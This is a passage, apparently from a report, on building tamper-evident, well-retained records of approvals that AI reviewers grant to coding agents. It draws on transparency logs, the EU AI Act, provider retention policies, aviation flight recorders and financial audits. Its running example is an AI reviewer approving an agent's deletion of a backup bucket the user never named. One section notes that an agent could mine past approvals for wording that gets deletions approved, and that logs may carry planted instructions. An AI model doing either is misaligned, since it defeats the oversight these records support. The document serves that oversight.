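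The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses an operator must corrupt. If every reader requires q signatures from the same n witnesses, any two sets of signers share at least 2q − n members. With three of five, they share at least one, so a single dishonest witness could be enough to support two logs. With four of five, they share at least three, all of whom would have to be dishonest, but the deployer can't get an acceptable checkpoint while two witnesses are offline.

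A 2022 message on the mailing list for Sigsum, a transparency log, explains that one witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view, meaning conflicting versions of the log. Another message there describes the worst case, in which two readers trust entirely different witnesses. The operator can then show each reader a different log without anyone noticing. The deployer's customers, insurer and auditors should therefore agree on one list of witnesses to trust.

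### Public blockchains compared with witnesses

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single operator can easily revise old entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses one to publish checkpoints of an agent's log. Its software links the agent's events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and posts a 32-byte hash that covers the batch and those before it. The events stay off the blockchain.

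The researchers tested the design by tampering with a synthetic log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed those at the last record, which has no later record to check it against. Adding the Merkle trees exposed all the edits and deletions. The checker detected split views only when the hashes were on the blockchain, and then it caught all ten.

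The simulated attacker apparently didn't recompute the rest of the chain after an edit, since the chain alone would otherwise have detected nothing. The test therefore shows what each layer adds, but not how well the first two would resist a deployer that rewrites everything.

The paper also estimates the cost of posting hashes for 100,000 events. The cheaper option is a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before recording them on the Ethereum blockchain.

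| Events per post | Time between posts, at one event a second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These are projections from 100 transactions on a test network and assumed prices. Records can be rewritten until they are posted, so the time between posts matters. A deployer with 50,000 approvals a month averages one about every 52 seconds, so a batch of 100 would take nearly an hour and a half to fill. Posting every 100 seconds, whether or not the batch is full, would cost about $60 a month on layer 2, so price is not a serious objection to posting that often.

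Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This helps when one company's agent delegates work to another's and the two have no auditor in common. But a reader has to know which blockchain account belongs to the deployer, which the deployer announces separately. A deployer that gave two customers different accounts could still show them different logs. The blockchain also doesn't store the approval records, so if the deployer loses them or refuses to release them, the published hash proves only that a log existed.

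The paper didn't measure any alternative to a blockchain, and it says a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. Most AI approvals meet that condition, since the deployer usually has contracts with its provider, insurer and larger customers and can use those contracts to name the witnesses.

Witnesses can also be quick. In February 2024, developers on the Sigsum mailing list were discussing delays of roughly one to ten seconds. For most deployers, a few witnesses with conflicting interests, such as a large customer, the insurer and an outside auditor, seem the better choice. A deployer that often deals with strangers could also post the same checkpoints on a blockchain.

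### False records

None of these methods ensures that a record is accurate when it is written. John Kelsey, one of the inventors of the changing keys, cautioned in a 2006 message that such logs work only if the machine "is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote*). Beshane's prototype, for example, makes later changes to the model name, user identity and time detectable, but it doesn't check these values when the calling software supplies them.

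Suppose the deployer's software had falsely recorded at 14:03:07 that the user named "db-backups-old". The hash chain, the signature and five witnesses would preserve that false statement. They would still help once the engineer compared the record with the user's actual message, because the deployer could no longer replace the statement with a better one without detection.

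## How long to keep records, who may read them and what may be erased

An engineer can expose a false record by comparing it with what the user typed, but only while the user's message still exists. A record should be kept for longer than the mistake it documents could go unnoticed. For example, if a company tests restoring its backups once a year, a bad deletion could go unnoticed for a year, and the engineer would then need time to investigate. Retention periods in aviation, finance and medicine range from hours for cockpit audio to years for accounts and patient files.

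In the running example, the mistake surfaced after three months. If the deployer had relied on a copy that its model provider deletes after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone for two months by then.

### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and while it is in use.

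Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the text on DATUREX's website, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An AI reviewer covered by Article 12 would have no such list.

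Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19, as quoted by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Six months is therefore the minimum, and logs should arguably be kept longer if a system's errors take a year to surface. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If the review runs on the provider's server, the deployer has no duty to keep a rendered input it never had. Other laws can also change the six-month period, and both articles specifically mention data protection law.

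None of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (EUR-Lex) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III fields, and medical devices and toys among the products.

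Even then, the rules will not cover most approvals by coding agents' reviewers, including the bucket deletion. A reviewer at an electricity company might qualify as a safety component, but the 2026 amendments narrowed that term. Orrick explains that it now excludes systems used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Losing a company's backups would not normally endanger either.

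Sharif's draft standard recommends keeping records for twelve months for high-risk systems, to allow for audits and investigations, and six months for all other systems. The draft, which expired in September 2026, wrongly attributes the legal minimum to Article 12.

### What the providers keep

The table below applies the providers' current retention periods to the running example. The periods come from OpenAI's page on API data, its help page on compliance logs, and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. An API is the interface through which a deployer's software sends requests to a model.

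| Data | Normal retention | Available after three months? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API: prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI API: conversations saved through its Conversations feature | Until deleted | Yes, if the deployer used it |
| OpenAI compliance logs | 30 days | Only if the deployer downloaded them |
| Anthropic API: most models | Prompts and answers not kept by default | No |
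| Anthropic API: Covered Models | 30 days | No |
| Anthropic: content its safety systems flagged | Up to two years | Possibly |
| Anthropic: transcripts of local Claude Code and Cowork sessions, through its Compliance API | Six years by default | Yes, unless the organisation set a shorter period |

Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable models, currently six versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt. Sonnet 5, the default reviewer in Claude Code, isn't a Covered Model, so a 30-day copy of its review may never have existed. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises only to delete API data within 30 days, so a deployer should not count on a copy lasting the full 30 days.

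The transcripts kept for six years would be the engineer's most promising source. They should contain the user's request and the agent's command, which are enough to check whether the agent followed the rule against deleting buckets that the user hasn't named. However, they cannot replace the rendered input.

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after it has responded, with exceptions such as legal duties and suspected abuse. Anthropic also keeps the results of its misuse classifiers, which are separate from auto mode's verdicts. The Compliance API doesn't capture local sessions under zero retention, so there is no six-year transcript of them.

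Zero retention makes the deployer's records more important. But when the permission check runs on Anthropic's server, only Anthropic could save the full rendered input. If it doesn't, nobody has that input once the verdict arrives.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across several requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of risk. Anthropic now has a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which sends the safety data to the customer's storage. In both systems, the customer's storage settings largely determine what an investigator will find.

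### Personal data and secrets in the input

The main reason to delete approval records is that their inputs may contain sensitive information. A command may include a password, and a conversation may include a customer's medical complaint that someone pasted in while fixing a bug, so a log that keeps every input in full is an attractive target for thieves. Disk space is rarely a good reason, because at 400 KB per rendered input, 50,000 approvals a month take up only about 20 GB.

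The GDPR requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Article 17 lets people demand erasure in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data. This right doesn't cover data that the organisation has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims. A deployer can't rely on the AI Act's six-month retention period for approvals that the Act doesn't cover, so it has to justify how long it keeps those records by its own need to investigate errors.

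Erasure also conflicts with the hash chain, because removing one record makes the next one fail verification. Sharif proposes replacing the erased record with a tombstone, a short entry that keeps the original's identifier, time and hash so that a checker can accept the broken link.

This makes lawful erasure possible, but a dishonest deployer could also replace record 212 with a tombstone that falsely cites a privacy request, and the chain would still pass. The original signature doesn't help, because it no longer matches the new content. An auditor should therefore ask for the erasure request and for a signature on the tombstone from someone outside the team under investigation.

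### Hashes without the content

Sharif would avoid most erasures by keeping raw inputs out of the audit trail. Each record would contain only hashes of the input, the output and the tool's arguments. Anyone who needs the text for debugging would keep it in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier.

If a log keeps only the hash of a user's message, such as "clean up the old backups", an engineer can use the hash to check whether a copy found in an old email is exact. If no copy survives, the engineer can't recover the message from the hash.

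Someone can recover simple data from a hash by guessing. The company had six buckets, so the engineer can hash six deletion commands and see which one matches. That is useful here, but the same method works on personal data. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, and a computer that tries 100 million a second can test them all in 100 seconds. Hash-only records therefore tend to lose the long, free-form text that an investigation needs, while exposing short values that privacy law protects.

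Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents guessing, provided the value stays secret. The deployer has to keep the value, because nobody can check the hash without it, and has to store it separately. If the deployer destroys the value, neither investigators nor thieves can use the hash.

### Destroying the key

A deployer can keep the content of inputs and still be able to erase it by encrypting each input with a different key. The hash chain covers the encrypted text, and the keys are stored separately. To erase an input, the deployer destroys its key. The encrypted text remains, so the chain stays intact, but every copy of that text, including backups, becomes unreadable.

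This only works if no backup contains the keys. An outsider can't verify that the deployer kept no copy, and Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys have the same weakness. Losing a key destroys evidence as thoroughly as deliberate erasure does, so each destruction needs a record of the date, the reason and the person who ordered it.

If one key encrypts the whole input, deleting that key when a customer asks for a phone number to be erased also makes the user's request and the storage policy unreadable. Separate keys for the policy, the user's messages and each retrieved document would limit the loss, but there would be many more keys to manage.

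### Redaction and different periods

Redaction removes sensitive details before storage, for example by replacing a password with a label. Investigators rarely need the password itself, so removing it loses little. But a replay on redacted text does not reproduce the original decision, and a filter that is too broad might remove "db-backups-old" as a confidential name. The deployer should exempt from the filter any fields that its policies need. Using the same label each time a value recurs lets an investigator tell that two commands had the same target without learning what it was.

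The deployer can also keep records longer when more is at stake. It might keep the full input for a test run for 30 days, and the full input for a deletion or payment until well after someone would notice a mistake. In both cases, it can keep the verdict, time and identifiers for longer than the full input, because they take little space and reveal less.

The retention period should depend on the type of action rather than the AI reviewer's own risk estimate, because a program can recognise a deletion without judging whether it is harmless. The reviewer approved the bucket deletion apparently because it took the bucket for an old backup that nobody needed, so it would probably have rated the action as low-risk. If that rating had set the period, the record would have been among the first to expire, even though the rating was wrong.

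### When a court forbids deletion

A court can override any of these schedules. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*).

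The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people. The district judge upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

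OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reports that its obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The company still holds some user data from April to September of that year, which only a small legal and security team can access. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes one of their lawyers alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence.

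The case concerned chat logs at a provider, but a court could issue a similar order for a deployer's approval records. In the US, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before any order, once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit. The engineer's failed restore might give the company reason to expect one, so someone must be able to stop automatic deletion, including the destruction of keys, on the same day. If the records are labelled by session and storage bucket, the company can propose a narrow hold instead of freezing everyone's data.

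The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. This benefits privacy, since a deployer can't be forced to hand over a record it never made, but it also leaves the deployer without evidence it might need in its own defence.

### Who may read the log

Approval records also show what employees typed all day, so a manager with free access could use them to monitor staff. It therefore makes sense to open full inputs only for a stated incident and to record every reading. Anthropic does something similar with the data it keeps from Covered Models. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as a safety flag, and every access goes into a log they can't alter.

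Deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with regulatory authorities. The amended AI Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer. These powers will seldom apply to an ordinary coding agent's approvals.

The people harmed by an approval have the weakest claim to see its record. A customer whose data was in the missing backup can request their own personal data under the GDPR, but the approval record may not contain any, since it holds the user's request, the bucket's name and the verdict. Without a contractual right to the record, the customer may have to sue to get it.

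A deployer could offer more without opening the whole log by releasing record 212, with other people's data removed, and an inclusion proof for the stored version. An independent auditor could then confirm that the redactions hide nothing relevant. Large customers could ask for this in their contracts before anything goes wrong.

Whether AI systems should read the log is harder to decide. An AI reviewer may need to see earlier denials to recognise a second attempt at the same action. OpenAI already has an AI agent do the first analysis of security alerts. But an agent that carries out actions and can search all past approvals could learn which wording gets a deletion approved. It might also find passwords from other sessions in the log. Young's tests with planted hints suggest that earlier verdicts can also sway a reviewer.

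The acting agent needs to read little more than the reason for its latest denial, and it should have no permission to change or delete records. The reviewer can receive selected earlier decisions from the same session, and the record should list them as part of the reviewer's input. For investigations, it is better to use a different model from the one under examination. Logs can contain text that an attacker planted, such as an instruction to report that nothing is wrong. The investigating model should therefore have no power to act on what it reads, and a person should check its findings against the original records.

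## Flight recorders

Aviation law specifies in advance what a flight record must contain, who takes charge of it after an accident and who may read it. An airliner carries two flight recorders, commonly called black boxes. Designers of logs for AI agents have borrowed the term "flight recorder", as in the Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues.

### What the two recorders store

The flight data recorder stores measurements, and US rules require 88 kinds for airliners built since August 2002, including altitude, airspeed, engine thrust and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, conversation and background noise. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators can use clicks and engine noise to work out when something happened or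 how fast an engine was turning. The recording also preserves what the pilots said they intended, which is the closest aviation comes to recording a rationale.

The flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder both overwrite their oldest data. The data recorder must hold at least 25 hours. The voice recorder held 30 minutes when it became mandatory in the 1960s, and later two hours.

A flight recorder's memory sits in an armoured, insulated capsule, usually near the tail. Under ED-112A, the industry's specification, it must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. A beacon on the case sends out sound pulses for at least 90 days so that searchers can find the recorder underwater.

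### Custody and the purpose of an inquiry

Airlines must carry flight recorders, and they don't investigate their own accidents. In the US, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the regulator, takes custody of them. The NTSB may publish a transcript of the cockpit audio but not the audio itself, and nobody may use the NTSB's conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

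Annex 13 to the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, contains the international rules for accident investigations. It requires the investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulator. Its best-known rule is that an inquiry's only aim is to prevent accidents, "and not to apportion blame or liability", as India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) puts it in the foreword to its *Preliminary Report* (2025) on a crash that year. Courts and prosecutors can still try to determine who is to blame, but in separate proceedings.

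### Alaska Airlines 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an emergency exit the airline doesn't need, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, with eight people slightly injured. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down had been missing since before Boeing delivered the plane.

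The voice recorder was undamaged, but it stored only two hours of audio. Under Alaska's manual, crews were supposed to cut the recorder's power after an accident if they could, but nobody did. The surviving audio begins about 80 minutes after the blowout, when the plane had already been on the ground for over an hour.

The data recorder and a third device, the quick access recorder, had both kept data from the whole flight. No rule requires a quick access recorder, but airlines use it to monitor routine flights. Boeing's engineers used its data to study how an unbolted plug could have stayed in place on earlier flights.

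None of these devices could have recorded why the bolts were missing, because the mistake happened in Boeing's factory in September 2023. Someone opened the plug so that other workers could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record listing the parts removed, the steps for putting them back and the inspections that must follow, but nobody created one. Someone later closed the plug without its bolts, when nobody from the team allowed to do that work was on duty. The NTSB never learned who opened or closed the plug.

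The missing document frustrated the investigators, and it had also let the plug go uninspected. Before insulation covered the area, an inspector signed it off after checking only the problems on file, such as the rivets. Without a removal record, the inspector had no indication that anyone had touched the plug. The same could happen with an AI reviewer. If a deployer's staff check a weekly sample of approved deletions drawn from the approval records, they will never check a deletion that has no record.

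The NTSB also asked why the record was missing. Boeing's instructions were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years, and they were involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and ineffective supervision by the regulator as a contributing factor. It could reach that conclusion without identifying a culprit because there was good physical evidence that the bolts were missing. The edges of the bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused, and a factory photograph showed the closed plug without them.

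If a busy person has to decide to create a record, it will sometimes be missing, which is another reason for software to store the approval before it lets the action run. Boeing's planned redesign of the plug uses a similar safeguard, since workers won't be able to fit the cabin wall panel unless extra retaining devices are engaged.

### From two hours to 25

The two-hour limit on cockpit voice recordings suited severe crashes, because a crash usually cuts the recorder's power and the last two hours survive. After a lesser incident, the plane keeps its power and the recorder keeps overwriting old audio. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where other planes were waiting and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. The recording was overwritten before the airline understood how serious the incident was. The NTSB says overwritten audio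 has hampered more than 20 of its investigations since October 2018.

A May 2024 US law required 25-hour voice recorders on new airliners from May 2025 and gave operators until 2030 to refit existing ones. The FAA wrote the requirement for new aircraft into its regulations in February 2026 and extended it to smaller types, with later deadlines. ICAO and the EU had required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021. The FAA puts the extra cost at no more than $5,209 per recorder, so the price of memory can't have been the main obstacle to longer recordings for some time. Pilots had also raised privacy objections.

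A bad approval is more like the San Francisco incident than a crash, because the system and its log keep running afterward, and so does whatever deletes old records. Nobody will know at the time that something has gone wrong, which is another reason to set retention periods by type of action.

### Jeju Air 2216

The opposite failure occurred on 29 December 2024, when a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit a concrete-reinforced embankment. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. Both recorders survived but had stopped about four minutes before the impact, at almost the moment the pilots declared an emergency after a bird strike.

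The recorders probably stopped because the plane lost electrical power. Newer voice recorders have a battery that keeps them running for about ten minutes if the aircraft's supply fails, but this plane dated from 2009 and didn't have one. Investigators had to piece together the last four minutes from radio recordings, airport video and the wreckage. They most needed to know which engine the crew had shut down and why, but much of that period was missing from the recordings.

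The two recorders were separate devices, but they depended on the same power supply. A deployer can make the same mistake by keeping its approval log and its independent log in one cloud account. An agent with permission to delete the backups might then delete both logs, or a single outage might stop both.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The aircraft had two recorders, one at each end, and each stored both flight data and audio. Investigators couldn't read the damaged rear recorder by the normal method. FLYING's *Air India Crash Investigation Focuses on Fuel Switches* reports that they recovered more than 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio from the front one.

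The recording gives a precise sequence of events. StratPost's *Timeline*, compiled from the preliminary report, puts liftoff at 08:08:39 and the start of the fuel cutoff at 08:08:42. The two switches that control the engines' fuel supply moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart, and the engines lost thrust. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. The switches began to return to "run" about ten seconds after the cutoff, too late for the aircraft to recover.

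The reason Air India Flight 171's engines shut down is still in dispute. The flight recorder stores an electrical signal for each fuel switch's position, which can't show whether a hand moved the switch. Airliners have no cockpit camera, although the NTSB has recommended one for years. Many readers of the preliminary report inferred that a pilot had cut the fuel, but the Federation of Indian Pilots rejects that. The federation takes its simulator tests, which Chitra describes in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*, as evidence that the switches stayed in "run" during the first seconds and that an electrical or system fault shut the engines down. A simulator reproduces what its makers know about the aircraft, so it may be a poor guide to an unknown fault.

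Hardware tests haven't settled the matter. In July 2026, the Indian government announced that an examination of a switch's locking mechanism had found no defect. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reports that the switch came from the crashed aircraft. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) instead links the test to a pilot's complaint about another Dreamliner that February. If the second account is right, the result provides little evidence about the switches on flight 171.

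The final report was still unpublished on 18 November 2026, when the government asked India's Supreme Court for another two to three weeks, according to Mehta in *Air India AI 171 Crash*. The target under Annex 13 is to publish within a year. The petitioners in that case, who include one pilot's father, also object that three of the five investigators came from the aviation regulator, so even with good recorders there is a dispute about who should interpret them.

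### When the manufacturer holds the data

Cars have a simpler device, the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The EU has required it in all new cars since July 2024. In the US, the recorder is optional, but the law regulates what it records and the data belongs to the car's owner. Under UN Regulation 157, cars that can drive themselves in traffic jams must also log when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. This log shows whether the driver or the system was in control, just as the type-of-approver field in an approval record shows what kind of approver made the decision.

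Modern cars also send much richer data to their manufacturers, which set the terms. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Miami in 2025, shows the risk. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

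Minutes after the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data, including video and information about what Autopilot had detected, then deleted its own copy. Police and the victims' lawyers asked for the data, but Tesla maintained that it didn't have it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert working for the victims eventually recovered the data from a chip in the car. Traces on the chip showed that the upload had succeeded, and Tesla then found the package on its own servers. The company denied hiding it deliberately.

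The jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and the driver the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages came to about $243 million. The victims would probably never have obtained the data if it had been fully erased from the car.

A deployer whose approvals run on a provider's server is in a similar position to that car's owner. It can improve its position by keeping a receipt for each review, with the request's identifier and a hash of what it sent. The receipt wouldn't show what the provider added to the input, but the provider could no longer deny receiving the request.

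### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one.

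They wanted the recorder to help establish responsibility as well as prevent a repeat, which is a broader purpose than Annex 13's. This makes it more important who controls the recorder, since a manufacturer that expects blame has a reason to get rid of the data.

The proposal led to research and standards, but apparently to no general legal requirement. Winfield and Jirotka developed it further in the RoboTIPS project, which planned mock accidents with volunteers as witnesses and investigators. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for the recorder in social robots, which talk to people or help them at home. Winfield also chaired the group that developed IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard that lists accident investigators among the people an autonomous system must be able to inform. Most robots have no regulator like aviation's, which could ground a plane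 that lacked a recorder.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

Several features of flight recorders suit AI reviewers. The recorder runs on every flight, so nobody has to predict which one will matter. It takes its data from sensors and microphones, not from entries written by the crew. Its required contents are the same for every airline, so an investigator knows what to expect. A deployer can copy all of this with software. It can also agree in its contracts that an outside investigator takes custody of the records after a serious loss, though it would have to find one, because no agency like the NTSB investigates AI approvals.

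The NTSB spent nearly 18 months investigating the door plug, but AI systems can make too many approvals for people to review each one. Spending just ten minutes on each of 50,000 approvals a month would take more than 8,300 hours, or about 50 full-time staff. Programs therefore have to select the approvals that people read, which requires records with separate, searchable fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of such fields with ordinary text searches in a test on three invented incidents. When they looked for decisions by a policy check, every result of the field search was relevant, compared with about one in 77 for the text search. The perfect score is unsurprising because the fields were designed for such questions, but the text search's low score is a reason to be wary of relying on plain text.

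For routine approvals, the quick access recorder may be a better model than the black box. Airlines analyse its data from ordinary flights to find bad habits before they cause an accident. A deployer could similarly look for a rising share of approved deletions where the user never named what to delete.

Physical evidence is the hardest part of a crash investigation to replace when auditing AI approvals. If a data recorder shows that the fuel was cut, the engine readings should show a loss of thrust, and the wreckage may confirm both. The cloud service's log can similarly corroborate a deletion, but no physical evidence can confirm the reason for an approval. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this problem by leaving out the model's reasoning. It stores the proposed action, the policy checks and their verdicts, any human approval, and what actually ran and changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues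 argue that reasoning text differs between providers and versions, that it may expose private or proprietary information, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

That is enough to establish what happened, but it leaves out evidence that aviation investigators value. The question one Air India pilot asked the other is among the most important facts in that case, even though nobody can be sure the answer was true. Similarly, a reviewer's written reasoning may be wrong about the cause and still show what the reviewer thought the user meant.

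AI reviewers are easier to investigate than pilots in one respect, because an engineer who still has the model snapshot can rerun an approval with one fact changed. Investigators can't rerun a flight this way, since they can't return the crew to the same cockpit with the same memories.

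## Financial audit trails

A large company can make hundreds of thousands of payments a year, so financial auditors deal with volumes closer to an AI reviewer's than crash investigators do. Auditors compare a sample of the payments with records that other people made.

### Following an entry in both directions

Suppose a company's ledger, its main book of accounts, shows a payment of $4,200 to a printing firm. An auditor starts from that entry and looks for the order, the delivery note, the invoice and the matching line on the bank statement. Auditors call this vouching. It tests occurrence, which means that the recorded event happened. If no documents exist, someone may have invented the purchase to take the money.

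The auditor also works in the other direction, from a delivery note in the warehouse to the ledger. This check, called tracing, tests completeness. If the delivery was never recorded, the company probably owes money that its accounts leave out. As Zhao points out, the international auditing standard ISA 315 treats occurrence and completeness as separate questions. A sample drawn from the ledger can test only occurrence.

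The cloud service's log serves the same purpose in an audit of AI approvals as delivery notes do in a financial audit. A program can check every deletion for a matching approval and every approval for a matching deletion, so a deployer needs samples only for questions of judgment, such as whether the user consented. If one approved deletion in a hundred went beyond the user's request, an auditor would have to read 299 randomly chosen approvals for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. Financial auditors often examine the largest items individually and sample the rest, and a deployer could do the same with deletions of production data.

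Some records differ for harmless reasons. A cheque written on 31 March may not reach the bank until 3 April, so the company's books and the bank statement differ at the end of the month. The accountant lists the cheque as outstanding and checks in April that it cleared. Similarly, a deletion approved at 23:59 may appear in the next day's log. Someone must be responsible for working through the list of unmatched items, or real gaps will be missed among the harmless ones.

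Auditors also check that the person who approved a payment didn't prepare it. An employee who can both add a supplier and approve its invoices can pay themselves. Companies usually split authorising payments, handling the money and keeping the books among different people. In the bucket deletion, the AI reviewer authorises the action, the acting agent has the password, and the logging system keeps the record.

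In AI systems, different account names are weak evidence of separation of duties. An acting agent and its reviewer may run on the same model, and may then misread an ambiguous phrase such as "the old backups" in the same way. An auditor should find out whether the agent can change the reviewer's instructions, choose what the reviewer receives, or edit the reviewer's records.

### Corrections under SEC Rule 17a-4

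Accountants correct a wrong ledger entry without erasing it. They post a second entry that cancels it and a third with the right figure, so a reader can follow the correction. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a similar aim for the electronic records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. From 1997, the rule required these firms to store the records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

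Many brokers run their business on databases that change constantly, so a record format that doesn't allow changes suited them badly. Sidley's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022) reports that the SEC adopted an alternative on 12 October 2022. A broker may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps every modification and deletion, along with when it was made and who made it. According to the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the system must be able to recreate an original record even after someone has modified or erased it.

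Suppose a software fault had labelled the bucket deletion "approved by user", and an administrator later changed the label to "approved by AI reviewer". In an ordinary database, the new label would overwrite the old one, and a customer's lawyer might suspect the company of shifting the blame. Under either version of the rule, the lawyer could read both labels. Neither version would establish that the correction was right, so the deployer should also store the reason and evidence for it.

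The newer option relies on software to record each change. An administrator with direct database access may be able to bypass that software, which is much harder to do with write-once storage.

The rule also doesn't cover drafts. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of a broker's daily record of purchases and sales, which needs an audit trail, though each update during the day does not. A deployer that applied the same exemption could easily discard too much, because a blocked request may look like a draft of the request that later got through, even though the block was a separate decision.

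Brokers must keep ledgers and customer account records for six years, and order records and most business communications for three. Both sets of records must be easily accessible for the first two years. These requirements do not cover a software company's approvals.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, discussed AI agents in its oversight report for 2026. It warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit. Its suggestions include storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. These suggestions match several rows of the minimum approval record, but the report creates no new legal duties.

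### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Some securities traded for one cent. Twelve days later, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the SEC, described reconstructing a few hours of trading as "an enormous undertaking". Staff had to work through millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points, which the industry had no standard way of recording or collecting.

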